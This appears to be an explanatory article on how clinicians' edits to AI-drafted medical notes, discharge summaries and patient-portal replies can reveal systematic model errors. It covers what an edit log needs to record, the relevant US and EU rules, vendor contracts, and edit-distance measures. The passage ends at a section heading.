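# Clinicians' edits to AI-drafted medical text as a warning of systematic errors

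## AI drafts in medicine and what an edit can reveal

Hospitals and medical practices now use large language models, which are programs trained on text to generate new text, to draft many clinical documents. A clinician reads the draft, edits it where needed, and signs or sends the result. When a doctor corrects a wrong dose, comparing the draft with the final text shows the software's error, and comparing several thousand such pairs may show that it makes the same error repeatedly. How much these comparisons reveal depends partly on the type of document, because the common types of draft are based on different source material and contain different kinds of errors.

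### Visit notes, hospital summaries and replies to patients

An AI scribe is software that turns a recorded consultation into a draft clinical note. *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment* (Merlino, Blue and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence. With the patient's consent, the software records the conversation. A language model then converts the recording into a formatted note inside the electronic health record (the database that holds patients' files), and the clinician reviews, edits and signs it. At Stanford Health Care, according to *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, physicians record on a phone app. Within minutes of the recording ending, draft text fills four sections of the note: the history of the present illness, the physical examination, the results, and the assessment and plan. Another section contains a statement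 that the clinician reviewed the text, but this does not show what, if anything, the clinician changed.

The model receives the words spoken in the room but lacks much of what the clinician knows. Paul Boyer, a psychotherapist at Kaiser Permanente in California, complains in a report by HealthDay (2026) that his AI scribe misses emotional tone, which can matter more than the words when a patient is manic. When he corrects a note for that reason, no one could tell why from a transcript.

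A discharge summary covers a whole hospital stay and gives the doctors who take over the patient's care the diagnoses, the treatment and the follow-up plan. Late or inadequate summaries raise the risk of medication errors and preventable readmissions, according to earlier research cited in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*. For these summaries, the model works from written notes. *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* describes a system at Imperial College Healthcare, a network of five hospitals in London. The system gives GPT-4 the notes from one stay with a template of instructions, and returns two sections, the clinical summary and the plan with requested actions. Other tools draft only the "hospital course", the account of what happened between admission and discharge. A hospital clinician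 corrects and signs the text. Because the model relies on other people's notes, a draft can copy them faithfully and still be wrong, for example by repeating an old medication list from the chart.

A patient sends a message through a portal (the clinic's secure website or app), and an AI model drafts a reply for a doctor or nurse to edit and send. Some systems also give the model extracts from the patient's record. If no clinician reads the draft before it is sent, there are no edits to learn from. PYMNTS's *As AI Listens In on Doctor Visits, States Are Writing the Rules* reports that California requires a disclaimer on such messages.

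Replies to patients probably rely more on the model's own medical knowledge than notes and summaries do, because the patient has asked a question and the message seldom contains the answer. When physicians reviewed 100 drafted replies for *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), they flagged at least one error in 57 of them. Of their flags, 54 were for clinical reasoning and 16 were for communication and readability. The physicians also flagged many more breaches of clinic workflow than the automated checkers did, so the 57 drafts did not necessarily all contain false medical information.

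### How many clinicians use them

Published adoption figures vary a great deal, mostly because they count different things. The American Medical Association surveyed US physicians in January and February 2026 for its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026). It found that 28% used AI for visit notes, medical charts or billing codes (up from 21% in 2024), 30% for discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes (up from 20%), and 19% for draft replies to portal messages (up from 9%). The survey's headline figure of 81% is much less useful because it adds the 72% who used at least one AI tool to the 9% who were unsure which tools their practice offered. TechTarget's *Survey* reports that 29% of 3,151 surveyed members of Doximity, a professional network for clinicians, used AI for voice-based documentation, which is close to the AMA's 28% for notes, charts and billing codes.

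Counts of hospitals give higher figures. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) classifies 62.6% of the 2,784 US hospitals that use health records from Epic, the largest supplier, as adopters in June 2025. A hospital counted as an adopter if its parent health system had installed an AI scribe or was still installing one, so the figure reflects availability more than use.

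Clinicians may use an AI scribe for only a small share of their visits even when it is widely available. Vanderbilt's medical center gave more than 2,400 clinicians access to one in January 2025, and by the end of March 20.1% of visit notes included it, according to *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* (2026). Merlino and colleagues report higher use at the Cleveland Clinic, in an article that its staff wrote with employees of the scribe's vendor, Ambience Healthcare. They report that more than 4,800 clinicians there have used the scribe across 3.5 million encounters, and that those who had used it at least 50 times turned it on for 70% of eligible visits. Stanford expected 30% adoption and got 48%, its project lead told Becker's Hospital Review (*Ambient AI adoption isn't going as planned — in a good way*).

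Estimates of how many British general practitioners use AI scribes differ widely. Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues (2026), in *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care*, found that 40% of 598 general practitioners currently used one, in 60% of their consultations on average. In August 2025, only 14% of 1,003 general practitioners reported using one in the survey behind *Ambient AI in primary care*. The sample of Derksen and colleagues was younger and more male than the profession, but this does not explain the gap, because weighting raised their figure to 43%. Use probably grew between the surveys, but growth alone seems unlikely to explain a near tripling, so anyone who quotes one figure should probably quote the other too.

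For edits, the number of conversations matters more than the number of users. Abridge, one of the larger scribe vendors, supports more than 100 million clinical conversations a year, according to PYMNTS. At that volume, a fault that affects one conversation in 100,000 would appear in a thousand patients' notes a year, and most clinicians would never see it.

### One wrong dose in ten clinics

In an invented example, ten clinics use the same AI scribe. In March the vendor updates the software, and it starts sometimes writing "50 mg" when the doctor says "fifteen milligrams" of methotrexate, an arthritis drug that patients take once a week. That month, one clinician in each clinic finds this error in a draft, corrects it in two seconds and signs. Everyone who uses a scribe has seen it get a number wrong, so none of the ten thinks about it again.

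Suppose the edits from all ten clinics are pooled and include 100 corrected doses for the month, ten from each clinic. Ninety of them have nothing in common. The drugs differ, some numbers were too high and others too low, and in one recording a child was crying. The other ten all change a methotrexate dose from 50 to 15, and all were made after the update. If methotrexate makes up 1% of prescriptions and dose errors were spread evenly across prescriptions, about one of the 100 corrections should be for methotrexate. The probability of ten or more by chance is below one in a million.

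The ninety scattered slips are random errors. Each has its own small cause, so collecting more of them will not reveal a common one. The ten methotrexate slips are a systematic error, meaning one that recurs under the same conditions because of a shared cause. A systematic error need not occur every time. The software in this story usually writes "15 mg" correctly, so no single clinician can tell a slip with a shared cause from an ordinary one.

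The methotrexate fault is also a model error, because the draft was wrong even though the input was right. The doctor audibly says "fifteen" in the recording. Model errors can be random or systematic, and this one is systematic because the update causes it.

A different fault can produce edits that look the same. Suppose a regulator cut the maximum daily dose of a drug from 40 mg to 20 mg last spring, after the model was trained. Ten patients ask through the portal how much they may take. All ten drafts give 40 mg, and ten clinicians change the number to 20. The patients' messages contained no mistake, and the software did not garble them. This is a knowledge error, a systematic error caused by wrong, outdated or missing medical knowledge in the model or its reference sources. Fixing the speech recognition would not help, because the right number is in the current guidance and not in the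 input.

Sometimes a doctor changes a dose that was correct when the software drafted the note. For example, a patient may phone after the visit to report dizziness, and the doctor then lowers the dose. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, call an edit ungrounded when nothing in the model's input supports it. They studied edits to notes from Abridge's scribe and estimated that over 45% of the edited notes contained at least one ungrounded edit. All of them have ties to Abridge. Comparing an edit with the model's input therefore helps to distinguish edits that correct a model error from those that add information the software never had.

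The same comparison works badly for knowledge errors. A clinician who corrects 40 mg to 20 mg draws on guidance that isn't in the patient's message, so the correction looks ungrounded under this definition, as does the dose that changed after a phone call. Jeong and colleagues filter out ungrounded edits before they retrain a model. This is sensible for their purpose, because a model trained on such edits may learn to invent facts, but someone looking for outdated medical knowledge would have to keep them.

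### The claim and its four conditions

Routine edits might expose a recurring fault before it harms patients, and they require no extra effort from clinicians. This claim still needs testing, but the methotrexate case shows its appeal. No patient took 50 mg, because ten clinicians caught the error. Their edits are records of near misses, and a clinician in a hurry could miss the same error in the next note.

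Another way to find errors is to ask clinicians to report them, but few do. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, examined 50,123 encounters in which physicians at a large US hospital system used Abridge's scribe. The physicians wrote comments on only 467 of these encounters, and 415 of the 470 physicians never wrote one. Wrong drug names, doses and instructions made up 18.5% of the comments that concerned safety, so the invented case is plausible. But if the ten clinicians behaved like those physicians, only about one of them would ever comment on anything. Dai and colleagues point out that physicians who don't comment aren't necessarily satisfied, because they may correct an error without reporting it. Leung, Coristine and Benis (2025), in *AI Scribes in Health Care*, repeated an earlier warning that nobody systematically collects data on clinical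 errors or harm that might stem from scribes.

Edits could fill part of that gap only if the system keeps the draft, the clinician notices the error, a reviewer can recognise the edit as a correction, and someone looks at the pattern of edits.

Identifying an edit requires both the AI's draft and the text that the clinician signed or sent, stored together as a draft-final pair. A signed note that reads "methotrexate 15 mg" looks like any other correct note, and only the pair shows that the software had written 50 mg. An edit log stores these pairs with their context, such as the model version, the clinician, the specialty and the time. In the invented case, the model version links the ten edits to the update.

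Ensuring that clinicians notice errors is harder than storing their edits. People tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, a habit called automation bias. If seven of the ten clinicians sign "50 mg" unchanged, seven patients have a dangerous dose in their records, and the log holds only three corrections, which could easily be mistaken for noise. If all ten sign it unchanged, the log holds no corrections. The log alone therefore can't show whether a low count of corrections reflects good drafts or poor checking.

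The edit must also be recognisable as corrective, meaning that it repairs an error or omission, because clinicians change text for many other reasons. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, physicians revised hospital-course summaries from 100 admissions toward a quality standard. On average, they edited 31.5% of the AI's text and 44.8% of the text written by other physicians. Doctors evidently edit each other's prose heavily, so the amount of editing is a poor measure of errors. The same problem arises with replies to patients. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) had nine ophthalmologists answer 144 questions about cataract surgery, some from scratch and some from AI drafts. The drafts were generally accurate, and much of the editing adapted generic answers to local practice and patients' expectations.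 Ten doctors might each add their own clinic's phone number, for example, without correcting any medical error.

The last condition depends partly on who holds the edits. If the ten clinics belong to one health system, the system can pool them. If they have ten owners, only the vendor is in a position to see all ten corrections. Abridge, one such vendor, says that it monitors clinicians' edits after it releases a model. Errors are easier to spot when a few vendors hold most of the edits, and three products account for more than 80% of the scribe installations in US hospitals on Epic. British general practitioners, however, named 34 different scribes to Derksen and colleagues. Most current users had picked theirs on a colleague's recommendation, and only about a quarter had a scribe that their practice had commissioned. A practice whose doctors each chose their own tool may have no common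 log to review, even if they all correct every error.

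## Recording the draft, the final text and their context

A signed note stays in the health record for years, but the AI draft behind it may exist only on a vendor's server, for as long as the vendor chooses to keep it. Once the draft is gone, nobody can work out what the clinician changed. A hospital that wants to learn from edits therefore has to decide, before the first draft arrives, what to store.

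### The fields of an edit log

The methotrexate fault in the ten invented clinics is a convenient test of a log. Comparing the draft with the final text reveals the fault, but a reviewer needs several more fields to explain it. Most of these fields take almost no effort to store at the time and are hard to recover later.

| Field | What a reviewer loses without it |
|---|---|
| Untouched draft | The error itself, since the signed note reads "15 mg" like any correct note |
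| Signed or sent text | The clinician's correction |
| Input (audio, transcript or chart extract) | Evidence of whether the software was wrong or the clinician added something new |
| Model and prompt version | The link between the fault and the March update |
| Template and section of the note | Faults that come from the layout, such as a heading that the model fills although nobody discussed the subject |
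| Specialty | Faults that affect one kind of clinic, and fair comparisons between products |
| Clinician, by name or code | Whether ten corrections come from ten people or from one person with a habit |
| Times of opening and signing | A rough sign of whether the clinician had time to read the draft |
| Later amendments | Errors that someone noticed only after the signature |

The input takes the most space and is the most sensitive field, but edits are often ambiguous without it. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared drafts with signed text at the University of California, Irvine, in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* In one example, "Keppra one pump BID" became "Keppra 500 mg BID" (Keppra is an epilepsy drug, and BID means twice a day). The draft is obviously wrong, but the two texts don't show where the 500 came from. The doctor may have said it aloud,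 in which case the software misheard, or may have looked it up in the chart after the patient left. Guo and colleagues described the changes without trying to infer the clinicians' motives, which seems wise for a study of paired texts.

A single version number may not be enough either. A scribe combines speech recognition, a language model and a prompt (the vendor's standing instructions to the model), and the vendor can change each of these separately. The methotrexate fault could come from the speech recognition, since "fifteen" and "fifty" sound alike, or from the language model garbling a correct transcript. For replies to patients, the log should also record the date of any reference source the software consulted. Otherwise, a reviewer who finds ten drafts with the old 40 mg limit can't tell whether the number came from the model's training or from an outdated guideline file.

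Recording each note's specialty and section helps when comparing two products. Clinicians at Irvine used two scribes, which Guo and colleagues call Vendor A and Vendor B. Changes to medication appeared in 32.2% of the edited passages from Vendor A and 22.1% of those from Vendor B. The sample from A also included more rheumatology notes (20, against 2 from B) and more assessment-and-plan sections (87, against 48). Rheumatologists prescribe many drugs, and prescriptions usually go in the plan. The gap may therefore reflect the kinds of notes in each sample rather than a weakness in A, and someone reading a log without these two fields would have no reason to suspect this.

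The log also has to include unedited drafts. Guo and colleagues sampled only notes with at least one edit, which suited their question, but nobody could calculate an error rate from a log built that way. Ten corrected methotrexate doses are much more alarming if the scribe wrote 20 drafts that mention the drug than if it wrote 20,000.

A log should stay open after the clinician signs, because clinicians sometimes amend a note later. Suppose a clinician signs a draft containing "50 mg", a pharmacist phones the next day, and the clinician adds a correction to the note. A log that closed at the signature would count this draft as one that needed no change, even though the pharmacist's call is better evidence of an error than most edits are. A reviewer should count these later corrections separately from edits made before signing.

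### Where the pair breaks

A visit note usually passes through at least two companies' software before it is signed. The scribe vendor's software drafts the note, and the clinician signs it in the hospital's record system. Either the draft or the final text can be lost or altered in the process.

Some clinicians correct the draft in the vendor's app before they transfer it. If the hospital treats the transferred text as the original draft, it will miss those corrections. In the methotrexate case, the recorded draft and the final text would both read "15 mg", and the log would not show the error. The hospital can prevent this only by saving the model's first output before anyone can edit it. Clinicians may also ask for a second draft with a different template, so the log needs to include every draft, its time, and which one the clinician used.

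The link between draft and final text can also break when the draft is transferred to the record. The scribes at Irvine deliver their drafts in sections, and clinicians choose which ones to insert. Guo and colleagues therefore paired texts by section and got 314 pairs from 200 notes. Comparing whole notes would treat each unused section as a large deletion. But a log that covers only the inserted sections omits drafts that were so bad that the clinician rejected them outright. A rejected section may also have been good but unnecessary, for example when the doctor had already typed up the physical examination. The log should record rejections separately and ideally let the clinician give a reason with one click.

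The draft is even harder to link to the final note when a doctor copies it by hand. If the scribe has no connection to the record system, the doctor can copy the draft from a browser window and paste it into the note. The record system then receives ordinary text with no identifier for the draft. Someone could try to match the two later by patient and time, but two short visits in a row, or a note finished in the evening, could easily produce a wrong match. British general practitioners who choose their own scribes may be especially prone to this, depending on how well each product connects to the practice's records.

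Scheduled deletion can remove the audio behind a draft before anyone reviews the edits. Suppose a vendor deletes audio after 30 days and the hospital reviews edits once a quarter. By the review, about two-thirds of the quarter's recordings will be gone. The reviewer may find ten corrections from 50 mg to 15 mg and have no way to check what most of the doctors said.

Ordinary technical problems also cause some losses. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) could obtain the vendor's editing figure for only 960 of the 7,545 notes in a pilot at UC Davis, and for none from dermatology, endocrinology, or obstetrics and gynecology. Missing whole specialties is more harmful than missing the same number of notes at random, because an error peculiar to one specialty could disappear from the data completely.

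Usually, the vendor starts with the input, the draft and the version number, and the hospital has the signed text, the clinician's specialty and any amendments, so neither can build a full log alone. At Irvine, the researchers had both the draft and the final text, from two vendors over about ten months, and processed them on secure systems under the hospital's control. At UC Davis, the vendor calculated the editing figure and passed on the result. A percentage doesn't show which words changed, so a hospital that receives nothing else can't look for a wrong dose.

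### Marking AI text inside the health record

A hospital could avoid some of these breaks by recording authorship in the health record. FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a widely used standard for exchanging health data, includes a record type called Provenance, which identifies a document, the people or devices that contributed to it, their roles, the time, and any earlier version it derives from. A hospital could use it to save the AI scribe's draft as one version, with the scribe listed as author, and the signed note as the next, with the clinician listed as reviser. The hospital would then still have both versions, linked to each other, even if the vendor deleted its copy.

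Authorship marks usually apply to whole documents. If an AI wrote 300 words of a note and a doctor wrote 40, the record lists both as authors without showing which of them wrote the dose. Comparing the AI draft with the final note would show this, but only if the hospital has kept the draft. Marking each passage separately would avoid the need for the draft, but the marks would have to survive cutting, pasting and retyping, which seems unlikely.

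Provenance is also useful after a clinician signs the note. Suppose a discharge summary written six months later repeats "methotrexate 50 mg" from a visit note. If each document links to its source, a reviewer can trace the dose back to the AI scribe and find the other documents that copied it. Without the links, the dose looks as if a doctor established it. Developers who train new models on old medical records have the same problem, since the models may learn earlier models' mistakes.

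A simpler practice is to add a sentence that discloses the use of AI. Becker's Hospital Review's *Should health systems disclose when they’re using AI?* describes one at UC San Diego Health. It tells patients that part of an AI-drafted portal message "was generated automatically" and that a named physician reviewed and edited it. This helps the patient but does little for a reviewer, because it doesn't identify which part was generated. And if the wording is the same every time, it will be wrong whenever the physician changed nothing. Stanford's standard statement that the clinician reviewed the text has a similar weakness.

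Software may still be able to recognise AI-drafted text that nobody marked. In *The detectability paradox*, a classifier separated AI-written from human-written medical reports in English and French with an accuracy of 0.98, which human experts could not match. That figure calls for some caution, because the researchers themselves examined whether traces left by removing patients' identifying details might have helped the classifier. Detection may show that a machine probably wrote a passage, but unlike an edit log, it can't recover the "50 mg" that the doctor deleted. At best, it could help a hospital estimate how many of its unmarked notes began as AI drafts.

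### What the rules require

The US federal rule that comes closest to requiring an edit log covers decision support, meaning software that gives clinicians alerts or advice. The rule is one of the criteria for certifying health-record software, and hospitals have a strong reason to buy certified products because their Medicare payments partly depend on it. *Decision support interventions* (2024), a guide from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), gives the text of the criterion, 45 CFR 170.315(b)(11). Certified software must let users give feedback on "evidence-based" interventions, such as an alert that applies a published guideline. It must also let a limited set of people export this feedback in a form that a computer can process. The export must include at least the intervention, the user, the action taken, any feedback given, the date and the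 location.

These fields are sensible, and several belong in an edit log too, but the list omits the draft, the final text, the input and the model version. The requirement was written for alerts, which a doctor accepts or dismisses, and it doesn't fit text that a doctor accepts after changing four words.

The feedback provision probably doesn't cover AI scribes, because it applies only to evidence-based interventions. The criterion has a separate category for "predictive" interventions, which ONC defines as technology that supports decision-making with models that derive relationships from training data, and whose output is a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. A language model learns from training data, but it is debatable whether a draft note supports a decision, and ONC leaves this judgment to the developer. Either answer leaves the tool outside the feedback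 provision.

A recent deregulatory rule, HTI-5, keeps the feedback requirement but renumbers it (b)(11)(ii)(B). The rule removes two other parts of the criterion: the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools, and the "source attributes", a set of facts about how a developer built and tested a tool. ONC proposed in December 2025 to remove 34 of its 60 certification criteria and, after many objections, removed 14. According to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026), ONC published the final rule on October 28, 2026, effective December 28.

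The source attributes for predictive tools included how often the developer updates the tool and how it monitors the tool's validity over time. A reviewer who suspects an update would want to know both. Losing this information may matter little in practice, because under the old text a developer could state that the update schedule was unavailable, and a general schedule wouldn't have shown which version wrote a particular draft. Regulators also argued that few clinicians ever looked at this information, as HealthDay reported while the rule was still a proposal. The American Hospital Association wanted to keep it, saying that hospitals struggle to learn how the AI tools they buy work.

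The final rule also keeps the privacy and security criteria, including those for auditable events and audit reports. An audit log typically records who opened or changed a file and when, so it could supply the times of opening and signing. But it may not preserve a draft's wording, and it may have no record of a draft that never left the vendor's app. Raj Ratwani, a safety researcher at the hospital system MedStar Health, told HealthDay in May 2026 that no federal safeguard exists to vet scribe software. HTI-5 doesn't appear to add one. Another proposal, HTI-6, could appear before the end of 2026, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026).

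The EU's AI Act contains a broader logging duty, though it may not cover many scribes. As adopted in 2024, the Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically. Once the duty applies, organisations that use such systems must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Medical software generally counts as high-risk if it is a medical device that an outside body has to assess. A scribe that only transcribes and summarises may not be high-risk, while one that suggests a diagnosis or a treatment is more likely to be. Even for high-risk systems, the Act requires logs of events that help to identify risks and monitor the system, but it doesn't specify the draft and the signed text, so a vendor could probably comply without storing both.

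### What a hospital has to secure by contract

These rules don't guarantee a hospital access to the pairs, so its contract with the vendor must. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) similarly advises healthcare providers to review their agreements, because many of the requirements that HTI-5 removed will now depend on contracts and market expectations. Some commenters on the proposal feared that vendors would sell the removed functions back to hospitals as premium features. Vendors could do the same with edit data, and a hospital has more bargaining power before it signs than after its doctors depend on the product.

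The most important contract term requires the vendor to send the hospital a copy of every unedited draft as soon as the software produces it, with an identifier that also appears in the final note. A hospital with these copies can cope with most of the other failures, including the vendor going out of business. The next most important term requires the vendor to label every draft with the version of each component and to give notice before any update. The hospital also needs access to the software's input for long enough to investigate a suspicious edit. A right to "reports" or "analytics" is a poor substitute because it lets the vendor decide what to count.

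The hospital and vendor should also agree in the contract on what the vendor may do with the edits. Rare faults are easiest to spot in pooled edits, so refusing to share them makes those faults harder to find. A hospital could reasonably agree to share its edits if the vendor reports any recurring error it finds in the pooled edits, including errors that other customers noticed first.

Confidentiality terms also matter, because they can keep a product's name out of published findings. Guo and colleagues withheld the names of both vendors at Irvine to preserve contractual and institutional confidentiality. HealthDay reports that researchers who compared 11 scribes for the Veterans Health Administration also left the vendors unnamed for "contractual reasons". A doctor who reads about a fault in "Vendor A" can't tell whether it affects the product they use. A hospital that finds a dangerous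 error should be free to name the product to other hospitals, and this is much easier to negotiate before an error is found.

### Whether to keep the drafts at all

There are serious reasons to delete drafts. They contain private information that the final note may not, sometimes because the clinician removed it on purpose. In one draft at UC Davis, the scribe recorded an anxiety medication as the patient's when it was the spouse's. Even after the doctor corrects the note, a stored draft still contains a false statement about the patient and private information about the spouse. Audio is more sensitive still, as it contains voices, family members' remarks and the patient's digressions. Keeping extra copies also increases the risk of theft.

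Clinicians also have reason to object, because a log with names and times shows who edits heavily, who barely edits and who signs within seconds. The vendor at UC Davis supplied an average editing figure for each physician, so such comparisons are already possible. Paul Boyer, the Kaiser Permanente psychotherapist, told HealthDay he worries that managers will use the expected time savings to schedule more patients. Managers could also use editing statistics when planning schedules. If clinicians think managers are watching, some may make pointless edits to look careful, which would spoil the data. Detecting a recurring error requires knowing how many different people corrected it, but not who they were. A code for each clinician is enough for most purposes, and a safety team outside the management line could hold the names.

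Litigation is harder to assess, because a stored draft could help either side. If the software wrote "50 mg" and the doctor changed it to "15 mg", the record shows that the doctor was paying attention. If the doctor signed "50 mg" four seconds after opening the draft, the record is strong evidence for the patient. A draft might also mention chest pain that the doctor deleted, and the doctor would have to explain why, perhaps years later. Hospitals may want to delete drafts for this reason, but deletion also destroys evidence that would clear a careful doctor, and in the United States a party that expects a lawsuit must generally preserve relevant evidence. A fixed deletion schedule that a hospital applies to everyone, and suspends when a dispute arises, is easier to defend than case-by-case deletion.

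The case for keeping the paired texts seems stronger than the case for keeping all the audio. Patterns appear in the texts, which a hospital can store apart from the main health record, with restricted access and codes in place of clinicians' names. For the audio, a reasonable compromise would be to delete most of it quickly but keep it longer when a drug, dose or diagnosis differs between the draft and the signed note. The hospital should also keep the audio for a random sample of unchanged notes, because otherwise it could not check drafts in which the clinician missed an error.

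## Measuring how much a draft was changed

Once a hospital has both the draft and the signed text, software can compare them and reduce the difference to a single number, the edit distance. Without anyone reading the notes, the hospital could rank them by how heavily doctors edited them, or plot a weekly average and watch for jumps. Because edit distance measures only how much text changed, it can be small even when a doctor has corrected a dangerous error, which may be a single word.

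### Counting changes word by word

The best-known edit distance is the Levenshtein distance, which Vladimir Levenshtein published in 1965. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another. Suppose an AI scribe drafts "Continue tacrolimus, repeat bloodwork" (tacrolimus is a drug that suppresses the immune system), and the doctor changes it to "Stop tacrolimus today, repeat bloodwork". Counted in words, the distance is two, with one replacement ("Stop" for "Continue") and one insertion ("today"). A computer calculates this distance by filling in a table.

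| | (nothing) | stop | tacrolimus | today | repeat | bloodwork |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| continue | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| tacrolimus | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| repeat | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| bloodwork | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The draft runs down the side and the final text runs along the top. Each cell holds the smallest number of edits needed to turn the draft's words up to that row into the final text's words up to that column. The top row needs only insertions (three to turn nothing into three words), and the left column needs only deletions. For every other cell, the computer compares the row's word with the column's word. If they match, it copies the number from the cell diagonally up and to the left, because keeping a word isn't an edit. If they differ, it takes the smallest number among the cells above, to the left and on that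 diagonal, and adds one. A step from above deletes a word, a step from the left inserts one, and a diagonal step replaces one. The bottom right cell holds the number of edits for the whole text, which is 2.

Guo and colleagues instead used the Myers algorithm on the notes from Irvine. It finds the shortest series of insertions and deletions that turns the draft into the final text. It tries no edits, then one, then two, and at each stage keeps only the attempts that have got furthest through the texts. With no edits, it can't get past the first word, because "continue" doesn't match "stop". One edit doesn't produce a match either. With two edits, it can delete "continue", insert "stop" and keep "tacrolimus", but "today" doesn't match the next word of the draft. A third edit inserts "today", the last two words match, and the comparison is complete.

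The Myers algorithm therefore counts three edits where Levenshtein counts two. Software often reports a deletion next to an insertion as one replacement, which makes the two counts agree in this example. Guo and colleagues evidently did something similar, since they counted 855 replacements, 556 insertions and 393 deletions in their 314 pairs. With either method, the list of changes is more useful than the count, because it shows a reviewer that "continue" became "stop".

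The differences in the list don't always match the doctor's decisions one to one. If the doctor stops tacrolimus in the plan and also deletes it from the medication list lower down, the software finds two differences, though the doctor made one decision. Conversely, a single rewritten sentence can both correct a dose and tidy the grammar. Jeong and colleagues therefore split each comparison into atomic edits, the smallest changes that each serve a single purpose of the clinician. Word-matching algorithms can't identify purpose, so they used a language model (GPT-4o) to do the splitting, which could introduce errors.

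### What the percentage is a percentage of

Two edits change a five-word sentence much more than a long note, so researchers usually divide the distance by a length. The common normalised form divides by the length of the longer text, so the result can't go above 100%. For the tacrolimus sentence, it is 2 ÷ 5, or 40%.

The percentage depends on the denominator. The vendor in the UC Davis pilot divided the number of word edits by the number of words in the final note, according to Taylor and colleagues. If a doctor cuts a 400-word draft to 100 words and changes nothing else, dividing by the longer text gives 75%, while dividing by the final note gives 300%. The highest figure for any UC Davis note was 100.0%, so either nobody there cut a note that severely or the vendor capped the result. A hospital comparing two vendors' editing figures should first ask for both formulas.

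The measured amount of change also depends on whether the software counts words or characters. Turning "hypotension" (low blood pressure) into "hypertension" (high blood pressure) takes two character edits, while turning "continue" into "stop" takes seven. If the software counts words, each change is a single replacement.

A single percentage also merges additions with deletions, which often have different causes. A deletion may remove something that the scribe invented, and an addition may supply something that it left out or never heard. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, 20 doctors used a scribe for 248 patients. The software wrote 44,589 words, and the doctors added 18,140 and deleted 2,274. In at least half of the notes they deleted nothing at all. Under the UC Davis vendor's formula, these doctors changed about 38% of the text, which sounds like a poor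 scribe, yet they removed only about 5% of what it wrote. (The totals don't quite reconcile. They imply 60,455 words in the final notes, and the study gives 54,140, so the count may have missed some deletions.)

### One word in a 400-word note

The tacrolimus sentence is adapted from a real case. Jinoos Yazdany, a rheumatologist who directs AI monitoring at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), described it at a National Academies workshop in April 2026, in slides published with Lee's *AI in Clinical Practice*. She and her patient had made a clear decision to stop the drug because of serious side effects, but the scribe wrote "Continue tacrolimus."

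Changing "continue" tacrolimus to "stop" in an otherwise correct 400-word note takes one edit, or 0.25% of the words, and reverses the treatment. Another doctor might prefer the social history before the family history and swap the two 100-word paragraphs. Neither algorithm can move text, so both have to delete 100 words in one place and insert them in another, which makes about 200 edits, or 50%. (Levenshtein may find slightly fewer if it can match common words such as "the".) The swap changes nothing for the patient but scores about 200 times as high as the tacrolimus correction.

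If this hospital reviews the most heavily edited 5% of its notes, the reviewer will see the swapped paragraphs but not the tacrolimus note, which will rank near the bottom with notes in which somebody fixed a typo.

A doctor could fix some serious errors in the UC Davis pilot's drafts by changing a few words. Physicians in the pilot rated errors from 0 to 5 by how much harm they could do if left uncorrected. One error rated 5 was a false statement that the patient should continue the current dose of metformin, a diabetes drug. Errors rated 4 included a wrong dose in the plan and an instruction to start aspirin that wasn't part of the plan.

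### Comparing meanings and medical concepts

Levenshtein and Myers are lexical measures, because they compare words or characters without regard to meaning. One alternative is to measure the change in meaning. A language model converts each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar content. The cosine similarity of the two lists, treated as vectors, is 1 when they point in the same direction and falls towards 0 as they diverge. The semantic distance is 1 minus the similarity.

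A semantic measure handles swapped paragraphs fairly well, since the note is still about the same patient and the same diseases. It is much less able to detect an edit that switches between "continue" and "stop" in the tacrolimus instruction. The two words appear in the same kinds of sentences, so models tend to give them similar numbers, and the other 399 words haven't changed. So although the measure is good at separating a note about pneumonia from one about a knee replacement, it is poor at separating two notes about the same transplant patient that give opposite instructions.

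A third approach compares clinical concepts. Software picks out the drugs, diagnoses, symptoms and tests in each text and looks them up in a medical dictionary that gives synonyms the same code. The distance is the number of concepts that appear in only one of the two texts. Replacing "high blood pressure" with "hypertension" therefore adds nothing to the distance. If a doctor adds a forgotten diagnosis, the distance goes up, even when the diagnosis is a single word.

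Comparing plain lists of concepts also gives a score of zero for the tacrolimus correction, because tacrolimus appears in both versions. The software has to record each drug's dose and status (started, continued or stopped), and whether each symptom is present or denied. Extracting these details is harder than spotting a drug's name, and every extraction mistake looks like an edit.

| Change in a 400-word note | Lexical distance | Semantic distance | Concept distance | Effect on care |
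|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Continue tacrolimus" to "Stop tacrolimus" | 0.25% | Probably tiny | Zero, unless the software records status | Reverses the treatment |
| "Methotrexate 50 mg" to "15 mg" | 0.25% | Probably tiny | Zero, unless the software records doses | Prevents an overdose |
| "High blood pressure" to "hypertension" | 0.75% | Probably tiny | Zero | None |
| Two 100-word paragraphs swapped | About 50% | Small | Zero | None |

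Concept distance with doses and status is the only one of these measures that would separate the top two rows from the bottom two, but it doesn't measure how much a difference matters. Stopping tacrolimus and stopping a vitamin pill would each count as one changed drug. Someone could give tacrolimus a higher weight, but that weight would come from a clinician's judgment about danger, not from the distance itself.

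### The UC Davis pilot

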